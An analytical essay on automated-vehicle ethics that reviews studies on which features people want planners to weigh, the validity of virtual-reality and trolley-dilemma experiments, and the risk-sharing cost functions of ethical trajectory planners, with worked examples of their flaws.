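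The acceptability ratings also cannot show whether participants would forgive a machine for a choice they disagreed with, because the automated car always made the choice that most people had made in earlier experiments. It never hit the three people or the child. In another study in the thesis, Benvegnù told participants that the manufacturer was legally liable when the driver had no control. They did not drive differently, but they felt less morally responsible for crashes that the semi-automated car caused.

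### What people want a vehicle to consider

Designers also need to decide which features of a scene a vehicle's planner should consider. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people aged 18 to 34 the same rating task as in the later comparison of drawings and animations. The scores nearly match those of the group that saw drawings, so both papers probably describe largely the same participants. The table shows some of the average ratings, out of 5, for critical scenes, such as brake failures, and for non-critical scenes from ordinary driving.

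| Feature | Critical scenes | Non-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Preserving the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The researchers treat the differences in the first four rows as significant. Participants cared more about the law and the car when nobody was likely to be hurt. About half thought the list was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

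Gros and colleagues want to use such features in an "ethical goal function", which gives each possible outcome x a score:

U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(Aᵢ(x)).

Here Aᵢ(x) is the amount of feature i in the outcome, uᵢ turns that amount into a value, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. The vehicle would choose the action with the best score. Because the ratings changed between the two kinds of scene, Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may have to change too.

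That does not follow, because someone with fixed values would also call physical harm less relevant when it is unlikely. If the planner multiplies each harm by its probability, physical harm counts for less in safe situations and the condition of the car counts for relatively more, even though the weights stay the same. Fixed weights would also avoid abrupt changes in driving. A planner with two sets of weights would need a boundary between critical and non-critical situations, and a tiny change in estimated risk could switch it from one set to the other.

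A planner also cannot use the ratings directly as weights. Suppose it scored injury and damage to the car from 0 to 1, multiplied these scores by the ratings for critical scenes, and chose the outcome with the lower result. Destroying an empty car would come to 1 × 2.01 = 2.01, while an injury scored at 0.4 would come to 0.4 × 4.61 = 1.84. The planner would injure someone to save the car, which these participants would surely reject. To find usable weights, researchers would have to ask how much of one thing people would give up for another. Gros and colleagues accept that turning their findings into working algorithms remains a challenge.

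The example scenes also use an empty vehicle. This keeps them simple but removes the conflict between occupants and pedestrians, where Kallioinen and colleagues found that people's positions mattered most.

### Stuck behind a cyclist

An everyday case shows how hard it is to turn the reasons for a driving decision into a rule. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. The experts watched a video of an automated vehicle coming up behind a cyclist traveling at half its speed. The passenger had an important meeting. The opposite lane was empty for the moment, but double yellow lines prohibited crossing into it, and no safe passing zone was in sight.

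The interviewers asked what would happen next and why. Experts who predicted the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited traffic law and safety. Those who predicted it would overtake gave more varied reasons, including saving time and not frustrating other drivers. Several expected the person in the car to take over and pass the cyclist manually, which would not be possible in a vehicle without a driver.

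Some experts also volunteered what the vehicle *should* do. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake even if that meant crossing the line. A car that stays behind a cyclist can make the cyclist uncomfortable, disrupt traffic and increase emissions. Safety was an argument for both choices, since overtaking is risky but a slow queue can also create risks.

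Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. The vehicle must always put safety first. It should obey the law by default, but carefully limited exceptions may be justified when the law conflicts with more important values. When strict compliance gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the vehicle should take the pragmatic option if safety is "fully maintained".

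That last condition matters most, and it is unclear. Overtaking nearly always adds some risk, so a vehicle that followed the condition literally might never pass anyone. One expert similarly said that a vehicle allowed no risk might not move at all. The guidelines need a limit on acceptable extra risk, and the interviews do not provide one. The interviews are also weak evidence about what is right, because the researchers asked for predictions and recruited experts, not a sample of cyclists. They did ask the experts to rank staying behind, squeezing past within the lane and using the opposite lane, but left those answers for later work.

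### Driving style and trust

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, found that longer overtaking times tended to go with higher ratings for safety and trust. The researchers had not predicted this, and the p-values of 0.04 and 0.05 are borderline. Taking longer to overtake may build trust, but people who already trust the car may also be in less of a hurry to overtake.

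Online clips can provide much more data. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who scored the risk they perceived in video clips of automated driving from 0 to 10. Such ratings could help developers find when a maneuver starts to feel dangerous. However, a maneuver can feel safe to a passenger and still be dangerous, for example when the vehicle passes a cyclist smoothly but leaves too little room.

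### A blind test of moral standards

In the Osnabrück and Padua experiments, researchers scripted the automated car's behavior. A more informative experiment would have people ride in, or walk in front of, a simulated vehicle run by a real ethical planner, without telling them which moral standard it follows. Cecchini and colleagues listed this kind of research as future work in 2026. Suitable software is available: *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares how a vehicle behaves in 683 simulated scenarios when its planner is set to different perspectives on risk.

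Participants could take turns as passenger, pedestrian and cyclist while the same scene ran under two standards. They would not be told which standard applied, so that they rated the driving rather than a description such as "minimizes total harm". Researchers would record the vehicle's speed, its distance from other road users and the risks it calculated, so that they could check whether it followed the standard on the same drives that participants rated. Braking and acceleration would have to be equally smooth under both standards, because passengers might otherwise mark one down for a jerky ride.

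A scene with a cyclist would be a good first test of these judgments. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), a simulated vehicle reaches its goal in 35 seconds if it stays behind a cyclist and in 18 seconds if it overtakes. Scores measure how well the maneuver serves the driver, the cyclist and a policymaker. They drop during the pass, when the car is close to the cyclist and out of its lane, and rise back to the maximum once it returns to its lane. A participant on a simulated bicycle could report whether their unease disappears as quickly.

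Cyclists might be content even when the records showed that the vehicle had broken its standard. Ratings would miss some faults however well researchers designed the experiment. Suppose one standard leads to 1 collision per 100,000 passes and another leads to 2. Nobody could tell them apart from a few rides, yet over ten million passes the second would cause about 200 collisions instead of 100. Kallioinen and colleagues cite a related question from Bonnefon and colleagues, who asked whether it would be acceptable for automated vehicles to harm fewer people overall if pedestrians made up a larger share of those harmed. To answer that, participants would need to see the totals as well as experience the driving.

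### Acceptance and rightness

People who approve of automated vehicles in general can still have specific doubts about them. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual reality study of pedestrians, 81.5% of participants believed that automated vehicles improve safety and intended to use them, but only 36% fully trusted how the vehicles behave.

Acceptance is limited evidence that a vehicle is acting rightly. Kallioinen and colleagues asked which of two actions was *more* acceptable, so participants who thought both were wrong still had to choose one. People may also approve of one vehicle but want to buy another. Kallioinen and colleagues recount that participants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* morally preferred a car that would sacrifice its occupants to save more people, but preferred to buy one that protects its occupants. Sales would reflect the preferences of buyers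 but not those of pedestrians, who do not choose which cars drive past them.

People may also accept a vehicle's decisions because they share a common prejudice. Participants in the study by Gros and colleagues gave social status the lowest scores, but another group might rate it highly. Gros and colleagues leave it to legislators to decide which features to use, and Kallioinen and colleagues warn against basing legal or ethical rules on answers to simplified dilemmas.

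Still, what people accept has some moral weight, because those who bear a risk have a claim to a say in it. A rule that informed people accept whether they are passengers, pedestrians or cyclists is less likely to sacrifice one group for the convenience of another. The evidence would be stronger if the same people judged from each position, knew the long-run effects and could reject every option.

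Objections can be useful even when they are mistaken. If cyclists dislike a pass that the planner scores as fair, developers should find out why. The planner may be ignoring something that matters, such as fear, or the cyclists may be overestimating the danger. If they are overestimating it, the pass may be safe enough, but the vehicle might still give them more room.

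## Whether behaviour in virtual reality matches behaviour in the world

A cyclist's unease in a simulator is useful to a developer only if cyclists on real roads would feel much the same. Researchers judge this by two standards. A simulator has absolute validity if measurements of people's responses, such as speed or braking distance, match those in reality. It has relative validity if a change in the situation shifts people's responses in the same direction in both settings, even if the measured values differ.

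Suppose drivers on a real road start braking 40 meters before a crosswalk in dry weather and 50 meters before it in rain. If drivers in a simulator also brake at 40 and 50 meters, the simulator has absolute validity for braking distance. If they brake at 30 and 38 meters, they brake later than on the road in both conditions, but rain makes them brake about a quarter farther from the crosswalk, as it does on the road, so the simulator has relative validity. If they brake at 40 meters in dry weather and 36 in rain, the simulator has neither type of validity. Its dry-weather figure matches the road, but a designer would wrongly conclude that rain makes drivers brake later.

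Relative validity is enough to find out which of two braking patterns pedestrians find less alarming, but setting a minimum passing distance in meters requires absolute validity. So would using the "value of life" numbers that the Osnabrück researchers fitted to drivers' choices, because those numbers depend on how often people spared each obstacle, not just which one they preferred. Researchers also have to check each measure separately, since a headset may reproduce how early people step into the road but distort where they look.

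### One crosswalk in two versions

In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) compared how pedestrians behaved in the real world and in virtual reality. Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 crossed in front of an automated car at a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and in a full-scale virtual copy of it. In the virtual version they wore a headset and motion sensors and walked across a real floor.

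Participants stood with their backs to the road and turned around when the car was about 40 meters away. The car approached at 30 km/h and stopped for them, braking either gently (0.9 m/s²) or later and harder (1.8 m/s²). A light on the front of the car changed from red to green in half of the trials, to show that the car had detected the pedestrian, and stayed off in the rest. Each participant experienced all four combinations of braking and light in a random order.

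| Measure | Virtual reality compared with the street, light off | Virtual reality compared with the street, light on |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car when deciding to cross | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Time from seeing the car to deciding | Longer, clearly so only with gentle braking | No clear difference |
| Time spent looking at the car while crossing | Longer | Longer |
| Feeling of safety | Lower, clearly so only with gentle braking | No clear difference |
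| How aggressive the braking seemed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Martín Serrano and colleagues conclude that people were more cautious in virtual reality than on the street when the light was off, and that this difference disappeared when it was on. The number of strides people took did not follow this pattern. With the light on and gentle braking, participants took an average of 3.29 strides in the four seconds around their decision on the street and 2.53 in virtual reality. With the light off and harder braking, the average was 2.28 in both.

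The experiment therefore gives little support for absolute validity and stronger but mixed support for relative validity. In both settings, gentle braking made people decide to cross while the car was farther away. The light had the same effect in both settings when the braking was gentle, but only in virtual reality when the braking was harder.

The relative importance of the light and the braking also differed between the street and virtual reality. On the street, people left a larger gap when the car braked gently without the light than when it braked harder with the light. In virtual reality, the two gaps did not differ significantly, and people felt safer with the light and harder braking than with gentle braking alone. A designer with only the virtual results might put money into lights when how the car brakes matters more.

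The researchers suspect that the virtual light stood out more than the real one, and suggest adjusting its brightness. Inexperience with headsets may also have contributed, because half the participants had never worn one and another third had done so only once.

The study had 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference where it found no clear one, as with the crossing distance when the light was on and the car braked gently (one-sided p = 0.12). Its main finding, that people were more cautious in virtual reality, is also less certain than it looks. The researchers reported more than 99% certainty for the trials without the light by combining four measures using Fisher's method, which assumes that the measures are independent. But two of them largely measure the same thing, because someone who watches an approaching car for longer will be closer to it when they decide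 to cross.

The street version was also very safe. A backup driver sat at the wheel, a supervisor in the back could trigger an emergency stop, and even the "aggressive" braking was mild. The comparison therefore covers how people respond to a car that is going to yield, but not to real danger.

Pappas, Rutkowski and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *Game and Simulation Design for Studying Pedestrian-Automated Vehicle Interactions*. They built a game-like simulator in which people guide a character across a street. They judge that virtual behaviour resembles real behaviour well enough to guide design choices, especially when actions in the simulation have consequences. The Alcalá results support this for braking, but not for the light.

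### Six mice and a button

For sacrificial choices, the nearest equivalent is an experiment that did not use virtual reality. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared people's answers to a hypothetical dilemma with what they did when they believed the harm was real.

First, 208 students rated ten written dilemmas online. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each participant that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

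In the laboratory, 84% of those who faced live mice made the utilitarian choice to press the button, compared with 66% of those who read about the mice. Approval of sacrifice in the ten written dilemmas predicted the choice in the written mouse dilemma (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no association) but did not significantly predict the choice in the laboratory (1.35). However, those in the laboratory who approved more of sacrifice pressed the button faster, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

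Psychopathic traits were associated with approval of sacrifice in written dilemmas, as in earlier research, but did not predict who pressed the button. Bostyn and colleagues infer that people who pressed it were trying to reduce suffering and did not simply lack empathy. This offers some reassurance that a utilitarian choice need not reveal indifference to the victim, though a decision about six mice is very different from one about six pedestrians.

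Afterward, participants were on average 55% sure that no shocks would have followed. Bostyn and colleagues point out that only 12 were completely certain of this, that average discomfort was 5.34 out of 7, and that leaving out the skeptics did not change the results. Still, the average participant thought a harmless outcome slightly more likely than a painful one. The laboratory participants also had a running clock and an experimenter in the room, unlike those who only read the scenario, so the groups differed in more than whether the mice were real.

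The 18-point difference is in the same direction as the one Patil and colleagues found between text and virtual trolley dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues see this as support for the virtual results. The agreement is an encouraging sign of relative validity, but it comes from comparing a dilemma about mice in a cage with one about people on a railway track. A stronger test would present the mouse dilemma in text, through a headset and with live mice, to see whether the virtual choices are closer to the real ones than the written choices are.

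### How much written answers predict

Evans and Brandt (2019) criticised the claim that written answers fail to predict behaviour, arguing that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish a difference between the groups. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed and conceded that their experiment was far too small for that test, but maintained that the association in the laboratory was at best weak.

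A single button press is also a poor measure of a person's moral outlook. Since 84% of participants made the same choice, there was little variation to predict. *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the evidence on predicting moral behaviour from such dilemmas "rather mixed" and criticizes many earlier studies for relying on single observations.

Other critics questioned whether prediction was the right test. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argued that few people ever face a trolley-like choice, but many judge those who do. Most people will likewise judge automated vehicles' decisions without having to make such decisions themselves. A moral standard based on people's considered judgments need not match what those people would do in an emergency. But behaviour in a simulator does need to match behaviour in the world when developers use it to predict when a pedestrian will step into the road.

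### Shocks for people

In 2018, Bostyn and colleagues argued that a real version of the dilemma could not use human victims, because researchers would need their consent and the dilemma requires unwilling victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues used human recipients anyway. Across two studies, 794 participants decided whether two people working with the researchers would receive a real, painful shock or a third person would receive it instead.

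In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that participants had answered written dilemmas two weeks earlier. To spare the pair, they had to approach the third person, make eye contact and press a button attached to that person's shoulder. The written answers did predict these choices, "moderately" according to the paper's abstract, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest." The mouse experiment may therefore have missed a weak association. The old objection about consent still applies, since participants were told they were dealing with volunteers.

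In one of the studies, the gender of the people at risk had no significant effect on what participants chose, whereas participants in the Osnabrück driving dilemmas tended to spare women. The experiments differ too much to say that real stakes remove this preference, but the difference in results is a reason not to program it into a vehicle based on choices made in virtual reality.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Some said they had deliberately done the opposite of what they did before. Others thought the pair could bear the shock better because they had each other. Still others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

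Driving experiments can easily miss this concern for fairness over time. If participants face one dilemma after another and try to spread the harm, their choices will look inconsistent in a model that treats each choice as separate. Automated vehicles raise a related problem, because a fleet that applies the same rule in every emergency may repeatedly put the same kind of road user at risk.

### From mild harm to fatal harm

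Researchers cannot arrange a real choice about who dies, so they cannot directly test whether people in a fatal virtual dilemma behave as they would in a real one. Crash records are a poor substitute because they seldom show what a driver saw, intended or had time to consider. Researchers therefore have to infer the validity of fatal dilemmas from milder cases.

*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes one possible way to test behaviour in the world, which is to stage losses less serious than death. In an earlier study, people's judgments followed the usual trolley pattern when the victims lost a job, income or property instead of their lives, and researchers can stage some losses of this kind for real. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had run real-life trolley experiments years before the one with mice. In one,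 participants' decisions affected how extra meals for children were distributed.

Bostyn and Roets reply that deciding about the children's meals is a different kind of choice from deciding about a shock to a mouse. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained no matter what participants decided. The children were also on another continent and would receive the food weeks later, so harm to a mouse in the same room is more immediate. Nobody knows which choice is the better guide to behaviour in a crash, where the harm is immediate and far worse than a shock.

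Any inference from mild harm to death assumes that the gap between virtual and real behavior stays about the same as the harm increases, which there is good reason to doubt. Pucci and Gagliardi quote researchers who ran an early virtual trolley experiment and warned that real actions have greater legal, reputational, physical and emotional consequences than virtual ones. Those real consequences grow with the harm, but a virtual death affects the participant about as little as a virtual bruise.

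Researchers could test, for minor harms, whether people make the same choices in virtual reality as in the world. They might stage the same choice in real and virtual form with a small loss of money, a mild shock and a stronger shock. If the share of people who redirected the harm differed between the two forms by 3 percentage points for the loss of money and 15 for the stronger shock, it would be reckless to assume a small difference for deaths. If the difference stayed at 3 points for all three harms, that assumption would be more reasonable, though still not certain.

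Ordinary driving mostly avoids the problem, because researchers can safely measure how early pedestrians cross in front of a yielding car on a real street and compare the result with a virtual copy of the street. Other researchers can also check the findings, which is a further argument for the everyday scenarios that Cecchini and colleagues recommend.

### Games, nausea and presence

Participants may also treat a virtual scene as a game. Pucci and Gagliardi summarize a critique that applies two criteria to well-known experiments. Context-realism is how plausible the situation is, and perspectival fidelity is how closely the participant's view and actions resemble those of someone really there.

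Most of the experiments do badly by these criteria. The trolley experiments put people straight into an emergency without explaining why they were there. In the one by Patil and colleagues, participants saw the rail yard from above, and the surviving characters stood motionless while others died. The voice in the virtual footbridge experiment may have kept participants from feeling that pushing the man was their own idea. The first Osnabrück driving experiment had a natural point of view, but the keyboard and the warning tone made it less realistic.

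At the Alcalá crosswalk, participants were more careful in virtual reality than in the real world when the light was off, and they looked at the car for longer. The researchers think participants may have been curious about the car and entertained by it. An artificial scene can apparently make people either more careful or more reckless, so researchers need a real-world comparison to correct for its effect.

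Presence, the feeling of being in the scene, seems necessary for validity, because people who do not feel present are only responding to a picture. But it does not guarantee validity. Participants at the virtual crosswalk rated the feeling of being at a crosswalk highly (4.34 on average) but gave somewhat lower ratings to the vehicle (3.94), which was the subject of the experiment. Some heard no engine, and some found none of the braking threatening.

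A stronger sense of presence does not reliably change moral choices. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving experiment with 17 people in which characters modeled on the participants increased presence and physical arousal, but not the number of harmful actions. But in an early trolley-like experiment, 89% of people made the utilitarian choice in an immersive projection room, compared with 67% at a desktop screen. Without a real-world version of the experiment, nobody can say which figure is closer to what people would do.

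Virtual reality can also make people feel sick, particularly in long sessions. Pappas and colleagues suggest scheduling breaks, though these interrupt the feeling of being in the virtual scene. Nausea might make a participant walk more slowly or rush a decision, and if the worst-affected participants drop out, the remaining sample is less representative. Participants also know that researchers are recording them and may act to make a good impression. Pucci and Gagliardi found that only a handful of virtual reality studies had controlled for this.

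### The case against convincing deaths

Many researchers value virtual reality because it lets them study situations that would be unethical to stage. The philosophers Erick Ramirez and Scott LaBarge object that this advantage shrinks as the technology improves. Their Equivalence Principle, as Pucci and Gagliardi report it, holds that if it would be wrong to give people an experience in reality, it is also wrong to give it to them in a "virtually real" setting, meaning one that participants respond to as though it were real.

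The principle concerns the participant, not the victim. Staging a real killing is wrong mainly because someone dies, which doesn't happen in a simulation. But it would also be wrong to trick someone into believing they had killed a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian was an actor who was unhurt. A perfectly convincing simulation could cause similar distress. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual person, and critics worried that this could traumatize them. Pucci and Gagliardi also report a concern that the footbridge dilemma teaches participants to see another person's body as a tool.

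Current simulators fall well short of this. Participants have agreed to take part, know that the people they see are not real, and can remove the headset. For a brief, unrealistic crash, consent and a careful conversation afterward probably protect most people adequately. Some participants still find it too much, as the dropouts from the Osnabrück experiment show, and it is hard to predict who will.

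Deceiving participants about the harm would make their choices more informative, but it would also remove much of their protection from distress. In the mouse experiment, 59 participants gave the highest possible rating for discomfort, even though the victims were not human. Colman and colleagues also objected to the deception because it might make people distrust later experiments. Bostyn and Roets defend using deception sparingly and say that they debriefed each person immediately.

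Researchers can reduce the distress by ending the scene before impact, as the Osnabrück group did. This records the decision, and little is lost by not showing the death if the aim is to learn which way people steer. Participants still know that nobody will be hurt, so the choice is no more realistic. A simulation that was better at making them forget this would represent a fatal crash more accurately, but putting anyone through it would be harder to justify.

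## Running ethical driving software in simulated traffic

In traffic simulations, the vehicle's own software drives, so researchers don't need human participants, who might be upset by a crash. They can replay the same dangerous moment repeatedly and change only the moral standard between runs. This requires an ethical planner, which is driving software that chooses its path partly by an explicit, numerical moral criterion. In the main examples so far, that criterion is a formula for sharing risk.

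In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a planner they built at the Technical University of Munich, based on recommendations by a European Commission expert group. They ran it through 2,000 simulated scenarios.

### One run, from scenario to outcome

Suppose the vehicle is coming up behind a cyclist. A run goes like this:

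1. The simulator loads a scenario, which contains the road layout, the vehicle's starting point and goal, and the movements of everyone else.
2. The planner generates many candidate paths, which differ in speed and in position across the road.
3. A neural network predicts where the cyclist will go. It gives a most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of other positions around it.
4. For every moment on every candidate path, the planner calculates the probability p of a collision.
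5. It estimates the harm H that the collision would do to each person, on a scale from 0 to 1.
6. It multiplies the two to get each person's risk, R = p × H, and keeps the highest value along the path.
7. It sorts the paths by whether they meet its requirements, including a limit on risk, and calculates a cost for each path in the best available group.
8. The vehicle follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, the other road users move, and the planner starts again from step 2.

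Afterward, the researchers have a record of the risks that the planner calculated and of any collisions that occurred.

In step 6, the planner keeps only the highest value because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent, so adding them up would be wrong. The drawback is that a path that keeps the car dangerously close to the cyclist for five seconds scores the same as one that does so for half a second.

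### From a collision to a number for harm

The harm estimate starts with how abruptly the crash would change each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with B,

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2·v(A)·v(B)·cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two come together. If a 1,500 kg car traveling at 15 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist doing 5 m/s, that speed is 10 m/s. With a combined mass of 90 kg for the cyclist and bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 m/s and the car's by about 0.6 m/s.

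A second formula converts this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area)).

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H is roughly the probability that the crash would seriously injure or kill the person, so a risk of 0.016 means a 1.6% chance of serious injury or death. The researchers deliberately did not rank death against lifelong disability. They also left out property damage and personal features such as age and gender, partly to comply with official guidance.

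### Total risk, equal risk and the worst-off

The planner combines several principles in its cost for risk. Three of them are, for n road users:

- **Total risk:** J(B) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is the average risk, which a utilitarian would minimize.
- **Equality:** J(E) = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users. It is zero when everyone faces the same risk.
- **The worst-off:** J(M) = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1.

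The third comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair arrangement does as well as possible for whoever fares worst. The planner applies this idea to harm rather than risk, so it identifies the person a collision would hurt most, however unlikely that collision is. To compensate for ignoring the probabilities, which are usually low, the researchers raised H to the power γ, which makes it smaller because H is below 1.

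An invented example shows how the principles can conflict. On path 1, the vehicle passes a cyclist slowly but closely. On path 2, it goes faster and leaves the cyclist more room, but comes near a parked truck on the other side. The example uses much higher risks than those in normal driving to keep the arithmetic readable.

| | Path 1 (slow, close) | Path 2 (fast, wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk, p × H | 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 | 0.0125 × 0.8 = 0.010 |
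| Occupant's risk, p × H | 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 |
| Average risk, J(B) | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Inequality, J(E) | 0.014 | 0 |
| Greatest harm, J(M) with γ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Path 1 has the lower total risk (0.018 against 0.020), but path 2 divides the risk equally. Path 1 scores 0.001 better on total risk and 0.014 worse on equality, so if these were the only two principles, path 2 would win unless total risk had more than 14 times the weight of equality.

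The worst-off principle favors path 1, where the greatest possible harm is 0.4. If it applied to risk instead, it would favor path 2, where the largest individual risk is 0.010, compared with 0.016 on path 1. Both are reasonable readings of "priority for the worst-off".

The numbers for harm are also far larger than those for risk. With all three weights set to 1 and γ = 1, path 1 scores 0.009 + 0.014 + 0.4 = 0.423 and path 2 scores 0.010 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.810, where lower is better, so the worst-off term largely determines the result. The planner switches to path 2 only when γ reaches about 20, which shrinks 0.8 to 0.012. The value of this seemingly technical exponent can therefore determine which moral principle governs the vehicle.

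Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) made a related criticism of the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Conflict alone is a weak objection, since people also care about both total harm and fairness. A weighted sum is one way to trade them off, though justifying the weights is a harder problem.

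### When equality helps nobody

A third path shows that the equality term can favor raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Path 3 has the same greatest harm as path 1 and leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.016, but it raises the occupant's from 0.002 to 0.016. The average risk rises to 0.016 and the inequality falls to zero. With equal weights, these two terms add up to 0.016, compared with 0.023 for path 1. The planner would therefore choose path 3, even though it makes the occupant eight times as likely to be seriously injured and does nothing for the cyclist.

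An equality term can reward software for raising the safest person's risk even when no one else becomes safer, a problem philosophers call the leveling-down objection to equality. For any number of people n on the road, raising that person's risk by a small amount d adds d/n to the average risk but takes 2d/n off the inequality term. Weighting the two terms equally, as Geisslinger and colleagues did in their simulations, therefore rewards the increase. Real candidate paths seldom differ in only one person's risk, and the terms for comfort and progress might prevent the worst choices, but a developer could avoid the problem by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

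### Blame and the limit on risk

Another part of the cost depends on who created the danger. The planner gives each road user a degree of responsibility r, from 0 up to but not including 1, and subtracts

J(R) = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

from the cost, using the same weight as for total risk. The more responsible people are for the danger, the less their own risk counts.

A road user can bear responsibility for a collision in three ways. They may be breaking a traffic rule, which the planner would detect by calculating every position they could legally reach. They may be driving a motor vehicle, which always carries a little responsibility because heavy, fast machines create most of the danger on the road. Or they may have had more opportunity to avoid the collision, like the driver behind in a rear-end crash. Considering responsibility is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping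 in front of automated vehicles just because the vehicles will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the planner will miss morally important facts, such as whether a pedestrian is careless or running for their life.

The formulas in the researchers' preprint do not prevent the planner from trying to endanger a responsible person without some benefit, although the researchers say that using the same weight for the total risk and responsibility terms does. The total risk term is divided by the number of road users, n, but the responsibility term is not, so the cost multiplies each person's risk by (1/n − r), where r is that person's responsibility. With two road users, the multiplier is negative for anyone with a responsibility above 0.5, so the cost falls as that person's risk rises. With ten road users, the threshold is 0.1. Dividing the responsibility term by n as well would fix this.

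The planner rejects any path that exceeds the limit on risk, no matter how much time it would save, as long as an acceptable path exists. For example, the vehicle stays behind a cyclist if overtaking is too risky. If no acceptable path exists, the planner considers only risk, ignoring comfort and progress.

The guidelines from Suryana and colleagues' interviews lacked this kind of limit. However, Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what the limit should be. They think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility, and they also leave the weights open. They planned user studies to find out which settings people prefer, though people's answers can change with the wording and the medium.

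### Two thousand scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners. The ethical one took into account total risk, how equally the risk was shared, and the risk to the worst-off person. A "selfish" one minimized only the risk to the automated vehicle, and a "standard" one ignored risk. The scenarios came from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners, and included city, country and highway driving in the US, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous.

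Most of the calculated risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each planner. The automated vehicle faced similar risk under the ethical and selfish planners, but other people faced much less under the ethical one. This was particularly true of pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the vehicle's rose. They still faced more risk than people in cars because a crash would injure them more severely.

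The results of the simulated crashes are less clear. Across all the crashes, the researchers found that the ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to people outside the vehicle. They attributed the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the first would also undermine the main result, which depends on the same risk model. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary by IEAI, the Munich institute that supported the work, reports that cyclists face higher risks under the selfish planner. This is true of the risks the software calculated, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the ethical planner injured fewer cyclists, for which the evidence is weak.

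The comparison also leaves out travel time and comfort. A vehicle can lower everyone's risk by driving more slowly, so without travel times it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from sharing risk more fairly rather than from driving more cautiously.

The test left out the responsibility term. The simulated road users followed fixed movements and did not react to the vehicle, so the researchers could not study whether blaming people for reckless behavior would discourage it. They could still have checked how the term affected the planner's choice of path. A scenario with one rule-breaking pedestrian might have exposed the problem with the missing division.

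### Risk as other road users see it

A driver who overtakes through someone's blind spot may know that the maneuver is safe, while the person being overtaken doesn't know it is happening. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for this difference. The vehicle calculates its own risk from the information it has about other road users, and estimates their risk from the information they probably have about it. It can then minimize its own risk (the "egoistic" setting), theirs ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective").

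The researchers criticize Geisslinger's planner for calculating risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective and for ignoring differences in uncertainty and severity. They are right about uncertainty but wrong about severity, because Geisslinger's harm formula gives the lighter party a larger change in speed, as in the example of the car and the cyclist.

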